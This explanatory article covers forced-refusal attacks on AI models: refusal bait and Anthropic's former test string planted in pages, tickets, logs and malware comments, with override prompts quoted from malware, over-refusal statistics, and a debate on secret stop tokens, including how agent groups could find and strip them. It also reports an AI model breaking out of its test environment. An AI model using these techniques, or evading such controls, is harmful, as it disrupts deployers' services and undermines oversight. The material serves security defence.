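# Attacks that trigger refusals and shutdowns across many services running the same AI model

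## How services share one model's safeguards, and how a refusal becomes an outage

Few organisations train their own large language models, which are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Most build on a model from a provider, the company that trains or hosts it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An organisation that builds a service this way is a deployer, and each service or agent it runs is a deployment. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Unrelated deployments often run on the same model and so share its safeguards. A safeguard is anything that makes the model refuse or stop for safety reasons, whether the provider trained it into the model or placed it around the model. Safeguards are meant to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer, but an attacker who learns what triggers them can also use them to stop legitimate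 work.

Suppose someone uploads a software package to a public code library, with alarming text in its description. The library's malware scanner reads the package on arrival. A week later, a developer at another company wants to use it, and an automated code reviewer reads it before approving the change. Meanwhile, a customer asks a software vendor's support bot what the package does, and the bot fetches the description to answer. The three deployers may have no connection to each other, but they all chose the same model, and it refuses all three times. The scanner returns no verdict, the review never finishes, and the customer gets an apology instead of an answer.

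The alarming paragraph is refusal bait, and it causes a forced refusal, in which an attacker deliberately makes a model refuse legitimate work. Forcing refusals is one kind of denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable to its rightful users. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model will read in order to change what the model does. A typical example is a web page with invisible text that tells an AI assistant to recommend one brand of kettle. Refusal bait doesn't need to contain an order like that, because its subject matter alone may be enough to trigger a refusal.

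The support bot in the example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the documents. When an employee asks about parental leave, for example, the system finds the right two pages of the staff handbook and the model answers from them. If outsiders can add pages to the collection, they can add a blocking document, which makes the model refuse a harmless question.

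### The layers that can stop a request

The deepest layer is the refusal behavior that the provider trains into the model by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Every deployment of the same model version has this layer. Its effect can vary a little with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. For example, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat site improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harm.

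Guard models are separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Anthropic calls its own "classifiers". In August 2026, for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 harmless and harmful test prompts to six commercial models and used the providers' metadata to see which layer stopped each refused prompt. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790, so about half of the refused prompts never reached the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 such blocks, and Google's two Gemini models had 38 and 19. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none at the input stage.

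Classifiers now cover small models too. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 among the models that have them. According to the page, when a classifier refuses a request, the deployer receives a successful response rather than an error. The response gives "refusal" as its stop reason, usually names a policy area such as cybersecurity or biology, and may have no content. The page warns that harmless work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the classifiers. A deployer can ask for a fallback, in which another model answers the refused request.

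The deployer's own code determines what happens next. It may retry, show a message or give up. Many deployers also add their own checks, which vary widely. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such defences on six open models. One, which makes the model examine a request before answering it, led Google's Gemma to refuse more than half of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts. Another, which rewords each request first, rarely caused refusals of harmless prompts, but it raised the share of unsafe prompts that Meta's Llama accepted from 7.5% to 31.5%.

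All deployments of a model share its trained refusals, and most share the provider's classifiers, but each deployer has its own checks and code. Some deployments don't share the same classifiers because providers make exceptions. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also offers vetted life scientists a more permissive set of safeguards.

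### Why safeguards misfire on harmless text

A false positive occurs when a safeguard treats harmless content as harmful. Over-refusal is a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, with or without an attacker. It is partly caused by how providers train models to refuse.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Training pairs this request with a refusal. But most of the request is harmless, including asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product. Nothing in the training separates those parts from the fraud, so the model comes to associate them with refusal too. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

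To test the idea they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to strip the harmful intent out of each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that lacked it, minimising a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests paired with answers)

Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71.4%, and the rate fell as the wording moved further from the original, to 70.6% for a close paraphrase, 64.3% for a version that could drop one element, and 45.4% for a loose rewrite.

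General-purpose harmless examples did little to prevent this. A model retrained with about 22,000 of them still refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless examples built from the triggers themselves, the refusal rate fell to 1.0%, but the success rate of harmful requests on one test set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

These are small open models under fairly extreme retraining, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, a crude method. Jordan found that a similar keyword count put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on only 20.9%. Still, miscounting would not easily produce a decline that tracks distance from the trigger so closely.

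In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open models. The classifiers could distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary harmless ones, but they mostly labelled harmless prompts of the kind that models over-refuse as malicious. If a model represents these harmless prompts and malicious ones that similarly, training it to refuse the malicious ones will tend to make it refuse the harmless ones too.

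Providers also deliberately set their classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these requests as a "safety margin", blocked so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In June 2026 it added a classifier against one reported bypass and accepted that routine coding and debugging would trigger more false positives. An attacker can therefore trigger a refusal with harmless text that falls inside the margin.

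### How often models refuse harmless requests

The answer depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. The table gives Jordan's August 2026 results on three public test sets, as the percentage of prompts blocked or refused. XSTest is an older set of safe prompts that contain sensitive words, OR-Bench-Hard collects prompts that strong models still tend to refuse, and FalseReject is a newer set built to provoke mistaken refusals. The first row shows blocks by the provider's classifier on Opus 5, and the other rows show refusals that the model itself wrote.

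| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, classifier | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Models now score almost perfectly on the old tests but not on the hard ones. The hard tests are a poor guide to everyday use, because their makers chose prompts that models tend to handle badly.

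Refusal rates on some subjects are far higher than any of these averages. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research prompts. In 60 trials each on its benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused almost nothing at baseline, even with the riskier prompts included. But under one alternative framing of the prompts, the refusal rate for Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. This matters for attacks because planted text can alter a request's framing.

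Fable 5's fallbacks and refusals are also concentrated in certain subjects. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to another model. In outside tests described in deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. A low average fallback rate offers little protection because an attacker can choose subjects where fallbacks are common.

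### The attack in formal terms

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, treat a safeguard as a function f that labels each request 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). A request joins the user's own words, u, to some text t that the software adds around them. In their setting t is a prompt template on the user's computer, but a fetched page or document can take the same place. The attacker replaces t with an altered text g(t). Writing + for joining two texts, the attacker wants the following to hold for every u in a set M of harmless requests:

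f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + g(t)) = 1

The attack's success rate is the share of user requests that the guard model rejects when the attacker's text is added to them. Against one guard model, a phrase of about 30 characters achieved a rate of over 97%. The attacker also wants the added text to be short and unlike known unsafe content, so that anyone checking the template will overlook it.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes f itself by corrupting the training data of the model or guard model. The result is f′, a function that returns 1 for harmless requests even when nobody has altered t. An attacker can also combine the methods in a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger, f′ returns the same results as f.

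Real deployments have several safeguard layers, f₁ to fₖ, and a request gets through only if all of them return 0, so f is the maximum of the layers. In a jailbreak, the better-known attack, someone words a request so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks exploit false negatives, which are harmful requests that a safeguard labels safe. A jailbreak has to get past every layer in its way, whereas a forced refusal needs only one layer to wrongly block a request. Adding layers is the usual remedy for jailbreaks, but it makes forced refusals easier unless the new layers are very precise.

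### Exhaustion attacks and ordinary over-refusal

Attackers can also deny service by making a model generate too much text. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write short openings that keep a model from ending its answer. Microsoft's Phi-3 then produced on average 2.7 times as much text as fits in its context window (the amount it can handle at once), and in 46% of trials it continued until it hit the experiment's limit. Such an attack slows responses and raises the bill. A forced refusal is quicker and cheaper, so monitoring for unusual load would probably miss it. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation, for example, has 412 input tokens (word pieces) and no output tokens.

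The two kinds of attack overlap when the guard model itself runs out of computing power. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that plants text in data an agent fetches, which makes the guard model reason at great length. The guard model used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal, and delays in complete systems grew by up to 148 times. Other agents that shared the guard model had to wait too. The researchers tuned their text on a single open model, and it worked on eight different guard models.

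Over-refusal without an attacker is the same error in f, but the user's own words cause it, so the user can often avoid it by changing the request. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 of the new versions drew no agreed refusal in four tries. Rewording the question doesn't help the victim of a forced refusal, because the offending text remains in a file or page that the user may never see.

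### From one refusal to an outage

A refusal affects one answer, while a halt is more serious because it stops a whole task, session, agent or service. Whether a refusal causes a halt depends largely on what the deployer's software does when a check does not finish. A system that fails open lets the item through, like a malware scanner that publishes a package when no verdict comes back, while a system that fails closed holds the item back, like a code reviewer that blocks every change until it gets an answer. The same refusal bait can therefore get malware past the scanner and stop a software team's work. *From Shield to Target* notes this risk for exhausted guard models too, since an attacker who slows the guard down can bypass it if the system fails open.

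A refusal can also go unnoticed. Anthropic returns it as a successful response, so a deployer's code that checks only for errors may treat an empty answer as a finished one. Retrying doesn't reliably help either. Jordan sent harmless prompts that a model had refused to the same model four more times and found that the first refusal was usually stable, although the exact share depended heavily on how disputed answers were counted. Each retry also uses up part of the deployer's rate limit, the cap on how much it can send in a given time. Fallback models have their own rate limits, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that if these are too low, fallbacks turn back into refusals under load. Bait that reaches many requests at once could create that load.

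Models receive the earlier turns of a conversation along with each new request, so an agent that has read a planted page may carry it into every later step. In *Handle streaming refusals*, an earlier documentation page, Anthropic told deployers to remove or change the refused turn in such cases. The refusal itself can also affect later responses. In Jordan's main experiment, an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance with the next request by 12 to 31 percentage points on five of nine models and raised it on two. The requests asked for blunt opinions about institutions, so the effect may differ considerably in size for code review or customer support. After a fallback, Anthropic's system records for about an hour which model took over the conversation and sends later turns that allow fallback straight to that model, so a deployment that keeps answering may be doing so on a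 less capable model.

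## A published test string that made Claude stop

In 2025 Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their applications handled refusals. Many applications stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. From Claude 4 onwards, Anthropic's classifiers could cut off a streamed answer partway through, leaving the application with a fragment of text and the stop reason "refusal", but no message to show the user. Developers had to write and test code for this case.

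The string gave developers a dependable way to get an answer cut off, so they could test how their software handled it. The security researcher Nick Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that it also spared them from writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's policies. Anthropic printed the string in the September 2025 version of its documentation page on streaming refusals and suggested sending it as the prompt. The string imitated only a classifier's refusal. When the model itself refused, the answer still arrived as ordinary text, and a request that failed an input or copyright check returned an error.

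The Claude test string is similar to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by design so that anyone can check a scanner without handling real malware. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent that the Claude string had stopped, makes this comparison and notes its limits. People run the EICAR file on their own machines to test their own scanners, whereas the agent met the refusal string on a page where someone else had put it. A scanner that flags the EICAR file also blocks only that file and goes on to the next, but Claude stopped working on the whole conversation.

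### How one string kept a conversation stopped

Suppose a software company uses Claude to answer support tickets, and a customer pastes the string at the bottom of one. The company's software sends the ticket to Claude along with its own instructions. The string triggers the classifier, which refuses the request. An employee then asks a new question in the same conversation. The software resends the earlier turns with each request, so the string triggers another refusal.

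This continues until the company removes or changes the ticket in the history. In the earlier notation, f(u + s) = 1 for every request u, where s is the string. An attacker had to know that the service ran on Claude, but didn't have to tune the text or know anything about the deployer's instructions.

Frichette lists other places where a model could encounter the string, including web pages, shared chats and the output of software tools. A web server's log records the addresses that visitors request. A visitor could request an address containing the string, and a coding assistant that later read the log to investigate a fault would stop. In a group chat with a shared history, one member could silence the assistant for everyone. Someone could also put the string in their own session to stop a bot that was checking whether they broke the rules. Because the string worked only on Claude, an outsider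 could also use it to check whether a service ran on Claude.

Frichette says this is a risk in how deployers build their software, not a vulnerability in Claude. That is only partly convincing. Deployers did choose to mix outsiders' text into their prompts, but reading outsiders' text is most of what a support bot or research agent does. Anthropic could have triggered the test with a setting in the request, which only the developer controls. Instead it used a piece of text, which anyone who can get text into the prompt can supply.

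### From testing aid to blocking tool

The string was public for months before people discussed it as an attack. Frichette credits the original post to Austin Parker and another example to Lizzie Moratti. In January 2026 Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what the page was seemed to stop it, presumably because the page contained the string. She expected people to put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or on websites to break scrapers (programs that collect pages automatically).

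On 21 January 2026, Peter Steinberger added a filter to Clawdbot, a personal assistant program that later became OpenClaw. He wrote in a code comment that the filter was meant to keep the string from "poisoning session transcripts". A log of a coding session on Traces shows the change. When the provider was Anthropic, the filter replaced the readable first part of the string with a harmless version marked as redacted. It cleaned only the new message, so the string could still appear in earlier turns or in web pages that the agent fetched.

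Steinberger also added a test that sent the first part of the string followed by random characters and checked that the model still replied. Anthropic's string had a fixed ending, so the random version probably would not have caused a refusal, and the test might have passed even without the filter.

Website owners saw a use for the string. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, put it on every page of his site. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the conversation.

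Claude often read pages from a stored copy shared among users, even when it reported downloading them, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to have its full effect. He tested it sooner by asking Claude for addresses it had not seen before. Claude ignored the string in the page's headers and in ordinary paragraphs, and stopped only when the string was marked up as computer code. Aphyr doesn't explain why, but the software that converts web pages for a model may alter some punctuation in ordinary text and leave code unchanged, so that only the code version still matched. A reader who had tried the string on his own sites without success commented that he had not used the code markup.

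Another reader complained that publishing the trick would prompt someone to release a tool that removed the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted the string kept secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation.

On 13 February 2026, another site owner wrote in *of agents and refusals* (2026) that the string had "made the rounds". He thought the easiest way to guard a code repository was to paste the string into the file of project instructions that Anthropic's coding tool reads. He knew of no equivalent for other companies' models. He also saw a social drawback, because other programmers might take the file as a sign that the project welcomed AI.

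### The Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026 the string stopped an agent running on Claude for most of a day. The agent wrote and edited Wikipedia articles under the account name TomWikiAssist. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a site that covers Wikipedia, gives the editors' side. Volunteers who check new articles flagged the agent's writing on 6 March, and it then disclosed that it was an AI. Wikipedia's rules forbade using AI to write articles from scratch. An editor put the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages for one another, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked the account.

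The agent's own post of 9 March, *The Refusal String Attack*, describes the same event from the agent's side. A scheduled program kept fetching the talk page, and each time the session ended without an error message, so the failure looked like a timeout, a rate limit or a bug. But the logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. The agent and its operator removed Wikipedia from its tasks, but the sessions kept failing, probably because text from earlier runs was still in the stored context. Finding the string took twelve hours. The operator then changed the code to replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the context.

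The published accounts disagree about whether the string worked. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote on 12 March that an editor had posted the string twice without affecting the agent's responses. A day later, in *fix(security)* (clawtom, 2026), the agent proposed a filter for NanoClaw, the software it ran on, and said that a filter had caught the attack. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) also reports that the string failed.

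The Wikipedian's chronology resolves most of the disagreement. The string worked in early March and failed when an editor tried it again some days later. An editor searched the public record of code changes and found that the operator had altered the software between the two attempts. That fits the agent's post of 9 March, and the later denials are accurate only for the second attempt. The agent's posts are weak evidence by themselves, since a model wrote them and the operator told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the episode. But the editors saw the account go quiet, and the operator would have had little reason to make the fix if the string had never worked.

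The filter that the agent proposed for NanoClaw checked the results of web searches and page downloads before they entered the model's context, which Steinberger's filter for Clawdbot had not done. In its 9 March post, the agent also described a stricter arrangement, in which one process fetches pages and a separate one does the reasoning. If a page stops the first process, the second never receives the text.

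### The end of the string

By May 2026 the string no longer worked. Frichette's article now opens with a warning that Anthropic has patched the behavior and that he keeps the page for historical interest. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* page no longer contained the string on 13 May 2026, though it still included the instruction to reset the conversation after a refusal. The November 2026 version doesn't contain the string either, and neither version mentions its withdrawal. The documentation therefore confirms only that Anthropic stopped offering the test, and the evidence that Claude stopped reacting to the string comes from Frichette.

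The patch removed one trigger but did not stop refusals from persisting within a conversation. In the November version, Anthropic still tells deployers to reset the conversation. Any text that a classifier blocks can therefore have the same effect as the string, though less predictably.

### How a refusal can suppress an audit

A refusal usually leaves the deployer without an answer, and sometimes the person who planted the text wants to prevent that answer. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the security and privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik applied this to automated audits. In his example, a company submits a design document or source code for assessment. A model reads it and decides which checks to run, such as comparing the document with a policy or extracting evidence from it. Other software then runs those checks.

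If the document contains the string, such as in a footer or a pasted log, the model stops before making any decision, so it runs no checks and collects no evidence. The program running the audit may record the stop as a normal finish, which makes the file look as if it was assessed with no findings. The company that submitted the document has then escaped the audit without having to deceive the model about what it contains.

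Olejnik describes a mechanism but reports no case of an audit that failed this way. The mechanism follows from how Anthropic delivers refusals. Deployers can submit many requests together as a batch, and according to the November documentation, a refused request in a batch comes back as "succeeded". An auditor who processed documents in a batch and counted only errors would miss the refusal. Frichette also lists malware that carried the string, intended for a malware analyst's model rather than an auditor's.

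Olejnik says that words associated with danger can also cause refusals, but their effect depends on the policy and the surrounding text, so an attacker can't rely on them as they could on the string, which worked regardless of context. When a document stops the model, he recommends marking it "assessment incomplete" and examining it another way. This works equally well against less predictable triggers, because it only requires noticing that the checks never ran.

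### Whether a site owner who turns a model away is an attacker

In a forced refusal, an attacker stops legitimate work. A site owner who uses the string could deny being an attacker and dispute that the work was legitimate. Aphyr put the string on his own site, explained publicly what it did, and was trying to reduce spam. Website owners have long told automated visitors to stay out, usually through a file called robots.txt, which works only if the visitor obeys it. The string enforced the same request. The Wikipedia editors could make a similar case, because TomWikiAssist was running without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, and the agent itself wrote that the block was fair.

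The string did much more than keep a model off a page. A visitor blocked from a website loses access only to that site, but a person whose assistant read the string could lose the whole conversation, including any unrelated work in it. The refusals would continue if the software replayed the history. TomWikiAssist's sessions kept failing even after its operator had taken Wikipedia off its task list. The person affected may also have done nothing that the owner objects to. Someone might ask Claude to explain open-source code before installing it, which the code's licence allows, with no intention of sending the project anything written by AI.

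The agent complained on its talk page that the string was "targeted interference" with its participation, and its operator also objected to the editors' use of the string. The agent's complaint is weak because an unapproved bot has no right to take part. The operator's complaint about the lost day of work is stronger, although he could have avoided the loss by asking for approval first.

Where someone puts the string probably matters more than why. The string is a crude form of access control when owners put it on their own pages with a visible notice, though it has side effects they may not have expected. It is denial of service when someone hides it in a software package that other people will install, or pastes it into someone else's ticket system, even if that person only dislikes AI. A deployment can't use this distinction to protect itself, because the model receives the same text in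 each case. A signal that made a model skip one page and continue its task would give owners most of what they wanted without harming users.

### Secret stop tokens inside models

Some writers on AI safety want to bring the idea back for a different purpose, to stop an agent that opens files it shouldn't. A developer would train the model to end its turn whenever a secret string appears in its context, then put that string in files that a well-behaved agent has no reason to open, such as those that hold passwords or a test environment's network settings.

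The persistence that troubled Clawdbot's users would be useful here, because some agents run inside a program that tells them to keep going whenever they stop. Because the secret string would still be in the context, such an agent would stop again each time until someone cleared the history and restarted the task.

A text filter outside the model would be cheaper and more reliable, and would need no training. But an agent that can edit the software around it might remove the filter, or copy itself to a machine without one. A trained response would be copied along with the model. It would be a backdoor, in the sense defined earlier, that the developer installed on purpose. The model would have to react almost every time the string appeared. The advocates would be less concerned about mistaken reactions to other text, but these would matter a good deal to deployers whose work stopped.

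The main objection, based on the history of Anthropic's string, is that anyone who learned the secret could plant it in malware, on websites or in support tickets, and stop every deployment of that model that read it. The damage could also last longer than with a filter, which a provider can change without touching the model. Removing a trained response means retraining the model and persuading deployers to move to the new version.

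Advocates reply that Anthropic never tried to keep its string secret, and that AI companies do manage to protect other secrets. They would use the stop token mainly for models that run inside the company, where a rogue agent could do the most harm and outsiders supply less of the text the models read. They also suggest that the software report a special stop reason when the token appears. Someone scanning a suspicious file would then know the stop was unusual, and could pass the file to a different model or delete the token. Advocates accept that there is no reliable way to give the public the token while keeping it from people who would misuse it.

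The token is harder to keep secret than most company secrets because it protects only the files that contain it, and every new copy is another chance for a person or an agent to find it. Agents working as a group could also search for it deliberately. If one of them stopped while reading a file of 1,024 lines, another could read half of the file, and whether it stopped would show which half contained the token. Ten rounds of halving would find the line and stop at most ten more agents. The rest could then filter the token out of everything they read.

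Using several tokens that look like ordinary identifiers would slow this search but not prevent it. Changing the tokens often would help more, but a model needs further training to learn each new one, so the check would have to move back into software outside the model, where an agent might be able to remove it. The scheme therefore looks more useful against a single agent that doesn't suspect the token exists than against a group that does.

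## Weapons text hidden in malware to make AI scanners refuse

Anthropic's test string stopped only Claude, and Anthropic could withdraw it. By June 2026 malware authors were trying to get the same effect with ordinary words about nuclear and biological weapons, which most models refuse to help with. They put the words in a comment, a note in the code that the computer skips when it runs the program but that an AI scanner may read when it checks the file.

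### The Hades packages

That month someone uploaded a series of malicious packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library Python programmers install code from. SC Media reported that the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages and announced another 23 a day later. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, some were infected versions of real tools that researchers use to analyse biological and patient data. Others had names one letter away from those of popular packages, to catch people who mistyped. Once installed, the Hades malware searched developers' computers and build servers for passwords, cloud keys and package-publishing tokens, one of which could be enough to publish more infected packages.

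The JavaScript file that did the stealing opened with a long comment, followed by the real program in scrambled form. The comment contained fake system instructions that, according to SC Media, told the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Socket concludes that the comment was meant for scanners that give a model the beginning of a file without marking it as untrusted. The model might then refuse, lose track of its task, or give a verdict before it reached the malware. Socket says this can happen in "weak pipelines" but doesn't name a scanner in which it did.

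The comment offered no protection against older methods, such as matching known patterns, measuring how random the text looks, or running the program and watching what it does. Socket's own AI scanner also flagged one of the packages, but this did not test the bait, because the package did not include the file containing the comment. It contained only a loader, a small program that searched the computer for that file, which held the stealing code. The loader alone was enough for the scanner to flag the package.

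### GuardBreaker

In August 2026 the security company ESET reported a simpler version of the trick, which it named GuardBreaker. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a group called UAC-0099 had used it in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group's script contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that fetches further malware.

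ESET describes UAC-0099 as aligned with Russia. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, adds that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has handed targets to Sandworm, which is linked to Russian military intelligence. So within about three months, the use of hidden weapons text had spread from thieves who steal developers' passwords to a group involved in a war.

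ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That fits the group's recent attacks, in which it also checked whether common analysis tools were running on the victim's machine. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group may have known nothing about the target's defences and included it in case a model read the file.

The malware on Frichette's list carried Anthropic's test string instead, and it lost whatever protection that gave it when Claude stopped reacting to the string. Making models ignore weapons text is harder, because no provider is likely to let its models help with nuclear weapons. A provider could train its safeguards to tolerate weapons text inside a program that a user asks the model to analyse, but it would then have to stop people from getting real weapons advice by putting their questions inside a program.

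### Two other tricks against AI scanners

Malware authors more often try to make the scanner report that the file is harmless. ESET reports that, in the same campaign as the Hades packages, the security company StepSecurity found a prompt telling any model that read the file to ignore the malicious code and call the package clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier malware sample with a message telling AI models to disregard their previous instructions. The sample looked like a prototype, and the message failed against some of the models Check Point Research tried. The malware's author had put the message in a text string rather than a comment, so a scanner that only removed comments would still have passed it to the model.

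The other trick is to flood the scanner with text. ESET describes a package on npm, the main public library for JavaScript code. The package's main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, to fill the model's context window and push that code outside what the model could analyse.

These tricks produce different results when they work. Text that misleads the model into classifying the file as harmless produces a "clean" verdict, which the rest of the system will probably accept. Flooding may produce an error, or a verdict based on the part of the file that fit in the model's input. Refusal bait produces no verdict, so its value to the attacker depends on how the deployer's software handles a refusal.

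Refusal bait might work even when a model has been trained to ignore instructions inside files, such as a message telling it to report the file as clean. The model might still refuse to analyze the file because it contains text about weapons, or the provider's classifier might block the request before the model reads it. This may be why the people behind the Hades campaign used both refusal bait and instructions to the model.

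### When a refusal lets malware through

Suppose a package library checks each upload with an AI scanner. Let d be the chance that the model recognises a piece of malware if it gives a verdict, and r the chance that refusal bait makes it refuse. Without bait, the malware gets through with probability 1 − d. With bait, the probability depends on whether the system fails open or closed:

Fails open: r + (1 − r)(1 − d)

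Fails closed: (1 − r)(1 − d)

Suppose a scanner catches malware with probability d, and bait makes it refuse with probability r. If the system fails open, letting files through after a refusal, the bait raises the malware's chance of getting through by rd. If it fails closed, holding those files back, the bait lowers that chance by r(1 − d), because the system holds back some malware that the model would have missed. For example, if the scanner catches 90% of malware and the bait works half the time, malware has a 10% chance of getting through without bait. With bait, it has a 55% chance if the system fails open and a 5% chance if it fails closed.

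Real systems usually have other checks. If a second check independently catches 80% of malware, the malware's chance of getting through the fail-open system falls from 55% to 11%, still well above the 2% it would have without bait. But weapons text in a software package is suspicious, and a simple pattern search can find it. If the bait raised the second check's detection rate to 98%, the malware's chance of getting through would be only 1.1%, which is lower than if the attacker had left the bait out.

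Failing closed protects against text that makes the model refuse, but not against text that persuades it to report the file as clean. The second kind works equally well whether a system fails open or closed, because the scanner still returns a verdict.

Failing closed also creates work, since someone has to examine each file that the system holds back. An attacker who wanted only to disrupt a library could upload many harmless packages with bait in them and leave its staff with a long queue. This would be an ordinary denial-of-service attack. ESET mentions a related risk, that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human approval.

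Whether a scanner fails open or closed matters less once an attacker is already inside a network, because there is nothing left to block. In *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) says that refusals can slow or halt the work of AI agents that security teams use to investigate intrusions, and that passing the case to a person takes time in which the attacker may finish the attack. A refusal can therefore help the attacker even when the software handles it correctly.

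AI models can also refuse security work when no one has planted bait, as happened in July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the company could run itself, delayed its response. A company without Hugging Face's experience in hosting such models would probably have lost more time.

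### How well the tricks work

Cisco's security research group, Talos, has studied malware that contains text aimed at AI scanners. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four malware families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman concludes that the text is easy to add but works inconsistently.

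The 35% figure measures "steered" outcomes, which can include a model wrongly reporting that a file is safe, not just refusals. Fetterman's category covers any malware with natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. The figure describes the best techniques, so the average was presumably lower. Weapons text could do better or worse than 35%, depending on the model and how the scanner presents the file to it.

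FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four families, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although the script contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four groups or individuals. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so their authors had apparently copied only the comment. This suggests that they thought it might work, but it is little evidence of whether it did.

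Talos found its samples by searching for the text. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the tool Talos used, which searches what malware databases already record about each file, such as text extracted from it, its behavior in a test environment and its antivirus labels. This means nobody has to download or run the malware. The tool has up to 24 search filters, including one for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. It then sorts the results using rules that first confirm that a file contains signs of AI use, then look for combinations of signs that suggest what the AI is for, and finally match the file to a known malware family.

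This method is well suited to finding comments like FRUITSHELL's, which address AI systems directly. But a filter for text addressed to AI systems could miss refusal bait like the GuardBreaker comment, which is written as an ordinary request and doesn't mention AI. The 84 samples may therefore underrepresent refusal bait.

Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect this kind of text, because a model has to be able to read it. This is a weakness of the technique if something other than the model looks for the text first, such as a pattern search, which can find a sentence about weapons with no risk of refusing.

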